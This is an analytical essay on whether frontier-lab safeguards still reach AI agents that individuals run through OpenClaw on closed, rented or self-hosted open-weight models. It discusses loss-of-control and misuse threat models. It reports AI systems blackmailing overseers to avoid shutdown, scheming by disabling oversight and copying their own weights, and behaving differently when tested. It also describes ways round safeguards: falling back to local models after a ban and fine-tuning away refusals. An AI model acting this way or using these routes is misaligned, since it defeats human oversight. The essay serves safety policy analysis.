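# Lab-Centered AI Safety and the Spread of Agents Run by Individuals

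## What an AI agent is made of and who controls each part

An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many plans for AI safety rely on these companies to decide who may use the models, for what, and under what supervision. Since late 2025, individuals have also been running capable agents with free software, and some use models that no frontier lab supervises. If anyone can run a capable agent, whether these plans still protect people depends largely on which parts of the agent a lab can control.

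OpenClaw, the best known of the free programs, began in November 2025 as WhatsApp Relay, a weekend project by the software developer Peter Steinberger. By his account on the OpenClaw website, he then called it Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. He renamed it Moltbot and, about two months into the project, OpenClaw. In February 2026 he announced on his blog, steipete.me, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would keep supporting it, as Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026).

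### The parts of an OpenClaw agent

Training a language model produces a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude, keeps the weights and sells access to the model over the internet. An open-weight model, such as Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot, has weights that anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A developer cannot recall weights once it has released them, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

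A model on its own takes in text and returns text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and a schedule. OpenClaw is a harness. When the owner sends a message, OpenClaw passes it to the model with a description of the available tools. The model may reply with a request to run a command or open a web page. OpenClaw carries out the request and sends the result back to the model, and this repeats until the model returns a final answer. The agent can also start work without a message, because OpenClaw prompts the model to go through a checklist every 30 minutes by default.

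Early agents made little use of that freedom. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026, four on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers then tried to break them over two weeks. The agents rarely scheduled work for themselves. They mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so the finding may not hold for an agent set up today.

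Plain text files hold the agent's personality and memory. SOUL.md describes its persona and limits, AGENTS.md its operating instructions, USER.md its owner, and MEMORY.md what it should remember long term. The harness loads these files at the start of a session because the model carries nothing over from the last one. OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md* states that "continuity lives in these files". The agent can rewrite all of them, including its own instructions. They are kept in a folder on the owner's machine, and OpenClaw stores transcripts of past sessions on the same disk. An owner can therefore replace the model and keep the agent's name, memories and standing tasks, though a differently trained model may act on them differently.

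The machine can be a laptop, a home server or a rented computer in a data center. A harness needs far less computing power than a model. *Star History Monthly Feb 2026* (Adela, 2026) describes one project that rebuilt OpenClaw's design for a five-dollar chip, and another, from the internet company Cloudflare, that runs OpenClaw on Cloudflare's network for roughly $40 a month.

The owner's settings determine what the agent can do on the machine, and the defaults are permissive. Shapira and colleagues note that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all local files, stored passwords and services. OpenClaw's maintainers state in its *Security trust model* that the agent also runs commands without asking for approval, which they call intentional for a machine with one trusted user.

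Lastly, the agent needs accounts for email, chat, a calendar, and perhaps a payment card. The owner supplies the passwords, but another company runs each account and can close it. Agents can also have trouble opening accounts, and those in *Agents of Chaos* needed considerable human help to sign up for email.

| Part | Who holds it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The lab, if closed; anyone with a copy, if open-weight | Whoever runs the computer that serves it: a lab, a hosting company or the owner |
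| Harness | The owner has a copy; the OpenClaw Foundation maintains the public code | The owner |
| Text files | The owner | The owner; the agent can also change or delete them |
| Machine | The owner or a cloud company | The owner, and the cloud company if the machine is rented |
| Accounts and passwords | The owner has the passwords; outside services run the accounts | The owner, or each service for its own account |

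The foundation can change the public code, but it doesn't control copies that people have already made. In August 2026, GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reported 81,000 forks, which are copies that others can develop on their own.

This division of control was new to many in the industry. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, argued in the company's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents* that OpenClaw challenges the common hypothesis that an agent can be reliable and safe only if one provider controls all of its model, memory, tools and security. She also thought such integration still matters for security in some domains.

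### Three ways of running an agent

An individual can run an agent on a lab's closed model, on an open-weight model rented from a hosting company, or on an open-weight model on their own hardware. OpenClaw's list of about fifty supported model services includes all three options.

Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes everyday uses such as booking flights. Suppose the owner texts the agent to find the email with the dates of a wedding and book the cheapest flight that fits. The model outputs a request to search the inbox, and the harness runs the search and sends the model the text of the email. Similar exchanges follow for the airline's website, the choice of flight and the payment. Whoever runs the model therefore receives nearly the whole job as text, including private email.

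On a closed model, that party is the lab. It can check each request with an automatic filter, refuse it, or close the customer's account. A flight booking would give the lab no reason to intervene. If the same agent started probing the airline's reservation system for weaknesses, the evidence would be in its requests, and the lab could stop answering them. It could not undo a command that the harness had already run, and it would not see files that the harness never sent.

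A lab can also restrict this route for reasons other than safety. In March 2026 Anthropic limited the use of Claude subscriptions in outside agent software such as OpenClaw. Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, promptly published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a guide to moving agents to the other two routes.

A user can rent an open-weight model by getting an access key and changing one setting. The hosting company then receives the wedding email and the flight search, and it can refuse the job or drop the customer. A frontier lab with closed models sees none of this data. The model's developer sees the data only if it also hosts the model, as Moonshot and DeepSeek can, since both sell access to their own models. A customer refused by one host can look for another that offers the same weights.

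When the model runs on the owner's own hardware, no outside company reads the exchange between harness and model. The email provider still sees a login, the airline a booking and the bank a charge, and each can block its own step, but none of them can see what the agent is working toward. OpenClaw's maintainers warn in *Local models* that this setup lacks the safety filters of hosted services. Any safeguards the developer trained into the weights come with the download, but they are relatively easy to remove, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

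Keeping the model on the user's own machine for privacy limits its capability, because the model has to fit the machine. OpenClaw's smallest ready-made option needs 8 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face suggested a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for a computer with 32 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends a 27-billion-parameter one for graphics cards with at least 24 gigabytes. A small model may answer a short question well but fail at the many steps of booking a flight, and the maintainers tell users to test for this problem.

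One agent can also combine a lab's model with a local one. The maintainers give a sample configuration with Claude as the main model and a local model as the first substitute. OpenClaw switches to the substitute, one turn at a time, when the main service returns an error. A refusal from Claude would not trigger the switch, because it is an ordinary reply. Closing the user's account probably would, and the agent could then finish its task without the lab seeing it.

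### What a lab-centered plan contains

A lab-centered plan tries to make AI safe mainly through measures that frontier labs apply to their models and users. Such plans address misuse, where a person directs an AI to do harm, and loss of control, where an AI acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. They rely on safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop harmful use or behavior.

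Labs first train the model to behave well and refuse harmful requests. Some attempts to get around this training succeed, so labs also add filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the two models in June, describes separate AI systems that examine requests to Fable 5. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or possible distillation (training one model on another's outputs), a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic set the filters to err on the side of caution, and they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

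Filters also fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, which is why developers layer several safeguards. Anthropic's layered safeguards did better. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work as if the safeguards were absent. The UK's AI Security Institute nonetheless made progress toward one in a brief test, and Anthropic expects someone to succeed eventually.

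Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that the filters miss. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so Anthropic keeps prompts and replies from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this policy even to customers who reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic can also ban users who break its rules. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed about 42,000 of those bans on appeal. The total also includes bans for breaches of the ordinary terms of service and for use from unsupported countries, so it is a poor measure of how many dangerous people Anthropic stopped.

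In a staged release, a lab gives its most capable model to a few vetted users first. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some filters lifted, and only approved partners may use it. OpenAI likewise gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models with the strongest hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

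Published safety frameworks set out when a lab will hold a model back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, among other dangers, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It sorts capabilities into tiers, and a model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI tests models against the tiers before deployment and commits not to deploy one whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. The document also serves to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, so parts of such plans are now backed by law.

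### The four assumptions

All this protects the public only if the labs have the most capable models, people reach those models through the labs, and the labs can watch what people do with them and withdraw access.

People must go through the labs to use closed models as long as nobody steals or copies those models. A thief with the weights could run a closed model just as anyone can run an open-weight one. OpenAI encrypts its unreleased weights and can require several people to approve access to them. Distillation is slower than theft, but it lets a competitor build a similar model from the closed model's answers alone and release it without safeguards.

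Labs have an incomplete view of what people do, even with the labs' own models. Some of Anthropic's business customers can use its older models without the company keeping any of their data, and for a limited time it offers eligible business customers the same arrangement for Fable. Its filters still check their requests as they arrive.

The power to withdraw access was tested on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It announced the end of the restrictions on June 30 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). An OpenClaw agent on Fable 5 lost its model for those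 weeks, while an agent on downloaded weights would have kept running. The shutdown was also crude, because it cut off hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, over a weakness that the company considered minor.

When an agent runs on a rented open-weight model, the hosting company can monitor it and cut it off instead of the lab, but no outsider can do so when the model runs on the owner's hardware. In both cases, the labs keep their lead in capability, if it lasts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model it had tested was 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyberattack tasks.

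## The view that control inside the frontier labs still decides the outcome

Some AI safety researchers worry little about agents that run beyond the labs' reach, mainly because the labs lead in capability. Andrew Dickson (2025), in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, recalls raising the risk with several of them in August 2024. Nearly all research on keeping AI under control dealt with models inside frontier labs, although powerful open-weight models were quickly becoming available to everyone else. The most common reply was that the best closed models would stay far enough ahead. Dickson disagrees, but he thinks some version of this reply is the majority view.

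### The argument from the lead

Dickson's account and the writings of people who hold the view yield an argument in four steps:

1. The abilities that would let an AI escape human control, or help someone kill very many people, appear first in the most capable models.
2. Frontier labs train those models, so they meet the danger before anyone else does.
3. Open-weight models reach the same level only months later, which leaves time to warn people and prepare.
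4. When they get there, stronger and well-behaved models can help defend against them.

None of these steps requires a lab to see or stop an agent on someone else's computer. An OpenClaw agent on a downloaded model may be outside every lab's control, but if the argument is right, it will also be weak compared with what its opponents have. An agent on a lab's closed model can be as strong as any the public can get, but the lab can cut it off. An agent on a rented open-weight model can use the best open-weight model available, which trails the best closed models by a measured lag of roughly half a year. A model small enough for a home computer usually trails by more.

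The blogger Scott Alexander defends the argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He estimates that the labs are about six months ahead of open-weight models and expects that lead to last. If the labs' models are aligned (they act as their developers intend) and open-weight models are dangerous, the labs' models would have "six months to warn us, prepare for the danger, and chart a strategy". Alexander thinks defenders would have the advantage over attackers even after that. He adds that people with an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it, so they don't become frontier labs themselves.

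That last point is too strong. A commenter on Dickson's post cited Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. By February 2025, people could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, by fine-tuning it (training the finished model further) on about a thousand worked examples. A model that looks harmless on release may therefore become more capable once a new technique spreads. These upgrades narrow the labs' lead but don't remove it, because the labs can use the same techniques on stronger models.

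Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued for the fourth step in another comment on the post. In his view "we're better off if some AI developers (preferably more powerful ones)" have aligned or controlled their models, even if others build misaligned AIs without safeguards. The safe models can help defend against attacks by the misaligned ones, compete with them for resources, and do research, including research on safety. He doesn't claim that the safe models would always win.

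### A plan built on lab measures

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a detailed plan of this type, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. It concerns AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at once. Amodei calls this AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be one or two years away.

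Most of Amodei's defenses against loss of control are things a lab does to its own models. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document of values and principles the model is supposed to follow in nearly every case. Its researchers examine the numbers inside the model for signs of deception or power-seeking that ordinary tests miss. The company also monitors its models in use, as far as customers allow, and publishes the problems it finds so that other companies can look for them. Amodei wants laws, starting with transparency requirements, to bind companies that do none of this.

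He also wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. He expects this to give democracies a lead of a few years, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. The reasoning is similar to the argument about open-weight models, but applied to countries instead of companies.

Amodei's essay of about 20,000 words never mentions open-weight models, though his picture of the danger suggests a defense of leaving them out. His country of geniuses is powerful partly because it has a data center and can run millions of copies, far more than the owner of one graphics card can. This defense is weaker for rented models, because a hosting company also has data centers and will run as many copies as a customer pays for, unless it notices something wrong.

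Amodei also gives reasons to doubt parts of the argument. He concedes that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices. He doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the supposedly good models might fail at the same time as the bad ones. Even a few misaligned copies could do great harm with a technology that favors the attacker. If he is right, Shlegeris's comparison still holds, but the safe models would be a weaker defense than the fourth step implies.

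### The dispute over "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, gave the boldest version of the argument in "AI 2027", a scenario he co-wrote in 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and soon produces superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything. Dickson (2025), in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI*, complained that the scenario mentions open source only once, in passing. In the scenario, a lab's model can by February 2028 plan the release of a mirror-life organism, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, that would probably destroy the biosphere. Dickson pointed out that if open-source models lag the labs by one year, anybody could have such a model by February 2029.

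Kokotajlo answered in the comments that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion it is "so long that it means irrelevance". In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. By the time the public had the dangerous model, he wrote, an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence data, it would probably find terrorists who were building a bioweapon and stop them. If some succeeded anyway, it would know how to limit the damage.

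Speed matters so much to him because it increases the amount of progress that a given lag represents. If AI made research ten times faster, a lag of one year would contain ten years of progress at the old pace, and an open-weight model would face opponents a decade ahead of it instead of one year. This assumes that the lag stays at a year, which requires that the developers of open-weight models don't get the same help from AI and catch up.

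Dickson asked for surveys or research to support the claim of irrelevance. Kokotajlo replied that it depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and referred him to the research behind "AI 2027". The reply therefore follows from the scenario's assumptions and gives no separate evidence for them. Kokotajlo said he was "not confident" in the reply and that "AI 2027" left the subject out partly because of "very limited space". He also thought that in the scenario's worse ending, the leading company would realistically strike first against any terrorist group or rival company that posed a real threat. A lab could hardly do that or run such surveillance by itself, so even this version of the view depends on a government.

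Kokotajlo's team has since recommended a much slower course. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. A delay changes the argument about open-weight models, because Kokotajlo's reply relied on superintelligent defenders arriving before those models became dangerous. If governments hold back only the labs, developers of open-weight models can use the extra years to catch up. Dickson had made a similar objection to the slower ending of "AI 2027", in which the world waits longer for what he called the "superintelligent AI policeman".

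### Loss of control and misuse

People often conflate the claim that the labs matter most for loss of control with the claim that they matter most for misuse. The labs' lead supports the claim about loss of control much better, at least where the fear is that an AI takes over.

An AI that tries to seize power must overcome everyone else, including people with stronger AIs, so its success depends on its relative strength. Amodei applies this reasoning to human actors in a footnote. He writes that seizing power depends on whether one actor can "amass enough strength to overcome everyone else", so he worries most about the strongest actors and those closest to AI. He worries more about small groups and individuals when the threat is destruction, because there are many more of them and they can cause it without much power wherever attack is far easier than defense.

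A model can be used for destruction if it is capable enough for the task, even if better models exist. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to guide someone without training in biology through making a dangerous virus, and an open-weight model reaches the same level in July. By then the labs have better models, but the open-weight model gives as much help as the closed one could have given in January, without a lab's filter. The six-month delay helps only if someone has used it to prepare.

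This case worries Amodei because a model could give people who want to kill at random the skill to make a biological weapon. Few of them have that skill now, and the people who do usually have careers and much to lose. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that language models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A virus also spreads by itself, while detection, vaccines and treatment have to reach many people quickly. He concludes that safeguards that prevent an attack will be the main line of defense until technology improves the odds of stopping one that has begun, and a lab can apply those safeguards only to its own models.

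Computing power also matters less here. An AI takeover might need a great deal of it, but a commenter on Dickson's post observed that giving clear instructions for a weapon and some help fixing laboratory errors would take only a trivial amount.

Attackers also need a motive. A reply defending "AI 2027" against Dickson's critique argued that few groups want to build "super viruses" at all, and that evidence of ten groups that wanted to but didn't know how would be much more worrying. This argument has little to do with the labs. Amodei also takes the rarity of the motive seriously, but he thinks it offers weak protection because one success would be enough.

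The labs' lead is more useful against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks defenders may be able to keep up in this field if they invest properly. The vetted partners who get the labs' strongest models early can find and repair flaws before an open-weight model can exploit them, but the lead protects only the software that someone repairs in those months.

Alexander treats takeover and human misuse as separate dangers. For takeover, he relies on the lead. He calls human misuse "more troubling" and relies on governments to react to it after early harms.

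Some losses of control also resemble misuse more than takeover. An agent that escaped its owner and copied itself across rented servers could commit fraud or damage computers without being the strongest AI in the world. The frontier labs' lead might help people track it down, but would not prevent harm in the meantime.

### What must be true for the argument to work

The lead has to be long enough for whatever people need to do with it. Six months may be enough to repair an important program, but it is very little time to pass a law. Epoch AI, a research group that Dickson quotes, called a lag of less than a year "short by the typical standards of legislation". Faster AI progress makes the labs' models stronger relative to open-weight ones, which helps the fourth step of the argument, but legislatures and vaccine factories still have the same six months. The lead is longer if it includes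 models that labs have trained but not released, provided the labs tell people what those models can do.

A lab also has to notice the danger. Amodei reports that in Anthropic's experiments, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its off switch, and that models from other major developers often did the same. Labs' own agents have since caused incidents outside such experiments, which fits the claim that trouble shows up in the labs first. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being tested, it behaved worse. Alexander expects an AI bent on takeover to hide its intentions until it is ready. A developer might therefore get the least warning about its most dangerous model.

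The lab must then be willing to share what it knows. When Dickson wrote in early 2025, Anthropic's disclosure commitments were probably the strongest of any lab, but they covered only summaries of tests on deployed models, not on models still in development. California and New York have since passed transparency laws for large AI companies, with Anthropic's support. Amodei notes that these laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they may not cover a smaller developer of open-weight models.

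Finally, other people have to act on the warning. Dickson points out that researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as serious evidence, and that a single developer who keeps releasing capable weights can undo the restraint of all the others. In a 2024 post that Dickson quotes, Shlegeris also doubted that catching an AI trying to escape would persuade developers to slow down or withdraw it. He had watched experts fail to agree even on what the text of a California AI bill said. The American order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 shows that a government can act decisively against a closed model. An order against an open-weight model would have to come before the developer released the weights, and the developer might be in another country.

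## The view that agents outside the labs defeat lab-centered plans

In two posts on the forum LessWrong, Andrew Dickson argues that lab-centered plans fail because they leave out everyone who runs a capable model outside a lab. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, from 2025, deals with AIs that escape their owners' control. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, from February 2026, adds misuse, especially biological weapons. Even so, Dickson doesn't support regulating open-source AI today. He calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and wants people to look for alternatives to regulation while they still have time.

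Most research on controlling AI assumes that whoever runs the system will take at least basic precautions. Dickson expects labs and governments to do so even when racing each other, because they have the money and the motive. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may take none. He cites ChaosGPT, an agent that an anonymous developer built in April 2023 and told to destroy humanity. It did no serious harm, and OpenAI could have cut it off because it relied on the company's models, but the case shows that somebody will give an agent such a goal.

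Shlegeris replied in the comments that Dickson had mixed up two questions. Shlegeris studies techniques for developers who want to reduce the risk, so he has to imagine such a developer in his research, but he isn't sure that every developer will be one.

### Three reasons lab measures fail

In the 2026 post, Dickson reviews the defenses Amodei had proposed a month earlier and gives three reasons they fail for open models.

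Users with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it until it stops refusing, whereas users of a closed model normally just send it text. Dickson adds that many developers of open models build in few safeguards to begin with, and he sees no evidence that newer training methods will hold up better. Users don't need to know how to fine-tune, since Stephen Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* described many open models that other people had already fine-tuned to remove their safeguards.

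An owner who runs an open model on their own hardware can leave out filters like Anthropic's. No one else, including the developer, can monitor the prompts or answers.

A lab can turn away a dangerous customer, but bad actors have access to open models by default because anyone can download them anonymously. Dickson considers this the main reason lab-centered plans fail, because nearly all of Amodei's defenses assume that bad actors don't have the weights.

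Removable safeguards matter more for misuse than for accidents. An owner who only wants help with email has no reason to remove them, so the agent keeps whatever good behavior the developer trained into it. For loss of control, Dickson argues instead that Anthropic learning to keep Claude under control does nothing for an agent that runs on a different model and whose owner takes no precautions. Other developers could copy Anthropic's methods, but nothing requires them to.

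### Four objections to waiting for a warning

Dickson also raises four objections to the idea that loss of control is mainly a problem for labs. In the 2025 post's summary, people who hold this view expect developers to stop releasing open models once the labs find a danger, either by choice or because governments force them to.

A lab that finds a problem may not report it. Dickson thinks labs have become more secretive and more interested in profit since about 2021, and he cites complaints from employees in 2024 as a reason to doubt that labs keep their promises. The transparency laws in California and New York have weakened this objection somewhat, but a lab still loses money if it reports a problem that delays a product.

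People also disagree about what would count as serious trouble. In a December 2024 study that Dickson cites, researchers gave models short work tasks in settings that encouraged scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Five models proved capable of it. The behaviors included slipping subtle mistakes into the work, trying to disable oversight, and copying what the model took to be its own weights to another server. Dickson reports that researchers disagreed significantly about whether such evidence was worrying, and that senior policymakers showed almost no concern. One of the five models was Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone had been able to download since July, about five months before the study came out.

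Özcan and colleagues found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries, and that developers have no common standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

Even a clear warning from one lab might not stop the others. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models should be safer against unintended harm, including from AIs that copy themselves, because many people can inspect them. Dickson says DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba have a similar attitude to open release, and he thinks one such company is enough to undo the others' restraint. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, describes a developer that evaluated an open-weight model and judged it safe to release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

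Finally, governments have not committed to act. A California bill, SB 1047, contained fairly modest provisions on open models. The AI researcher Andrew Ng called it an attack on open source, an alliance of companies including IBM, Meta and Intel opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Support for open models has since broadened. Scott Alexander reports in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that in July 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, signed a letter in favor of open weights. He adds that parts of the Trump administration lean against open-weight models, largely because China makes the best ones, but have not explicitly asked for a full ban.

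These objections make it unlikely that a lab's warning would stop releases within a few months. They weaken Shlegeris's argument that well-behaved models can defend against bad ones less, because he already allows for dangerous AIs built without safeguards. To rebut that argument, Dickson has to show that the defending models would arrive too late or lose.

Dickson uses biology as his example. On a test of the knowledge needed for weapons of mass destruction, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, against 60% for human experts. A January 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with bioweapons. Dickson assumes that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so by his reckoning they had already caught up with o1, a 2024 model, when he wrote. Yet the army of superintelligences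 that Kokotajlo expects will protect the public was "nowhere to be found". This suggests that some of the danger could arrive before the defenders. It doesn't refute Kokotajlo, whose scenario has that army at work in 2028, and a high test score doesn't prove that a novice could make a virus.

### Which measures reach which agents

Dickson mostly treats open models as one group, but renting a model from a hosting company is different from running one at home. The table below applies his argument to each measure in a lab-centered plan, assuming a user who wants to get around that measure. "Works" means that the measure is usually effective.

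| Measure | Lab's closed model | Rented open-weight model | Open-weight model on own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works | In part: the customer may find a host that offers a version without refusals | Fails: the owner can remove the refusals |
| Filtering requests and replies | Works | In part: only if the host runs a filter | Fails: the owner can leave the filter out |
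| Monitoring use over time | Works, except where the lab keeps no data | In part: the host can do it, but the customer can divide the work among several hosts | Fails: no outsider sees the exchange |
| Banning users | Works | In part: a banned customer can go to another host | Fails: the owner has no account to lose |
| Giving vetted users access first | Works | Fails once the weights are public | Fails once the weights are public |
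| Withdrawing a model from use | Works | In part: every host would have to drop it | Fails: existing copies keep running |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Works | In part: until some developer releases an equally capable one | In part: until some developer releases an equally capable one |

None of Dickson's three reasons applies to an OpenClaw agent that runs on Claude, because Anthropic can still refuse its requests. So the spread of free harnesses doesn't by itself defeat lab-centered plans.

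The host of a rented model can filter, monitor and ban as a lab does, but it doesn't have to. A plan that relied on hosts would have to get many companies in several countries to behave like a careful lab, because a customer refused by careful hosts needs to find only one that isn't careful.

Dickson's challenge fully holds only for agents on people's own hardware. Once a capable open-weight model is public, no measure in the table can stop such an agent against its owner's wishes. Dickson limits the point about monitoring to "hardware they control". Most of these agents can use only models that fit on a home computer, but a company, a state or a rich criminal group can buy enough hardware to run the strongest open-weight models. Someone can also rent bare machines in a data center and load the weights there. The cloud company could switch those machines off, but it wouldn't ordinarily read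 what the model writes.

### The surveillance dilemma

If labs can't reach these agents, governments could try to ban the models. Dickson argues in the 2025 post that a ban would be far harder than most people realize.

A ban on open models would have to cover the whole world, because companies would otherwise move their work to a country that allowed them, and one powerful AI out of control in any country could harm people everywhere. Dickson thinks at least the United States, the European Union, China and Russia would have to agree before open models caught up.

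Weights could also leak. When Meta gave selected researchers access to an early Llama model in 2023, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan within a week. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Goedecke raises the stranger possibility that a closed model could escape its lab by getting its own weights released.

The state would then have to find the people who kept copies. Laws against pirated films have largely failed for decades, and severe penalties have not removed child abuse images from the internet. Dickson infers that a serious ban would need extreme penalties and surveillance. He compares it to philosopher Nick Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", a thought experiment in which the state watches everyone all the time.

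Governments could instead leave the models legal and catch the people who misuse them, but Dickson thinks this also leads to surveillance. In the 2026 post, he objects that Kokotajlo's way of stopping terrorists seems to require the United States to watch most users of open models worldwide by about 2028. "AI 2027" mentions no such system. Amodei can't easily use surveillance to fill the gap in his own plan, because he wants strict limits on surveillance with powerful AI and would count some large-scale uses of it as crimes against humanity.

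Dickson doesn't recommend surveillance either. He doubts any country could impose it on the rest of the world, even with superintelligence, and he values open models as a check on the labs' power. He fears people will soon have to choose between mass surveillance and a risk of catastrophe, and he says nobody has proposed another option.

This dilemma arises only if a single user could cause a catastrophe and nothing except watching users could prevent it, so the failure of lab measures doesn't establish it.

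Shlegeris addresses the first condition in *Two different meanings of "misuse"*. He argues that weak actors gaining powerful AI is a huge problem only if AI doesn't strengthen the defenders to a similar degree. That might be the case for a new virus, but it probably isn't for fraud by agents. Police do a useful job if they catch most of the fraudsters, but catching most of the people building a pandemic virus may not be enough to prevent a pandemic. Dickson's standard of preventing nearly all public access therefore makes sense for the virus but is too strict for the fraud.

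The claim that only surveillance remains is harder to defend. A government can act before release, when it has to deal with a few developers instead of millions of users. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer opens a model only as far as tests show is safe. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) lists limits on open-sourcing the most powerful models, along with criminal penalties and "hardening" society against misuse. Hardening doesn't require anyone to know who is running a model. For example, fixing a software flaw blocks attacks that rely on it, whether the attacker uses Claude, a rented Kimi or a model on a home computer.

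The comparison with film piracy also leaves out the training of new models. Anyone with a copy of a film or a model's weights can spread it, but only a few organizations can train a model near the frontier. A law can regulate these organizations without searches of personal computers, provided that their governments cooperate.

Dickson's dilemma does hold in a narrower case. Suppose a public model can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, and nobody has prepared vaccines or other defenses. Rules about release would then come too late, and hosts could do nothing about copies on private machines. Even surveillance of internet traffic might fail, because a model running on its owner's computer need not send anything out. The state would have to watch the owner or the materials the owner buys.

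### Other answers to the dilemma

Commenters on the 2025 post suggested several alternatives a year before Dickson wrote that none were available. One assumed that bad actors would have dangerous models anyway, and wanted labs to devote far more computing power to defense than to offense and disclose what they do with the rest. Another argued that scarce computing power would still hinder a group that needed many agents at once.

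Another commenter wanted a clear limit on open releases. Developers would stop releasing models openly before the models could do AI research on their own or achieve full autonomous replication and adaptation, which means copying themselves, obtaining resources and adjusting to obstacles without human help. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a post from 2024, had called for a nonproliferation treaty before AIs reach that point. Such a limit would restrain developers, so governments wouldn't have to watch every user.

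Measuring which models cross the line is difficult because a cheap upgrade can push a model over it after release. One reply therefore proposed limiting the computing power used in training, which nobody can change afterwards. But a limit strict enough to allow for future upgrades might cover Llama 3, and the commenter who had proposed the line answered that it was already too late to ban that model.

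One commenter saw no viable plan except for governments to shut down all frontier AI development immediately. A shutdown that included open-weight developers would prevent more dangerous releases without policing users. But it would need the kind of worldwide agreement that Dickson considers so hard to reach, and it would leave existing models in circulation.

Alexander has a different answer to the objection that governments haven't committed to act. He thinks they rarely prepare for a disaster but react strongly to a small one. He forecasts that criminals will use open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, and that governments will then panic and ban the models. He expects something similar with biology. Most bioterrorists are bad at carrying out attacks, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks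 twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a minor attack would set off the ban before a huge one is possible.

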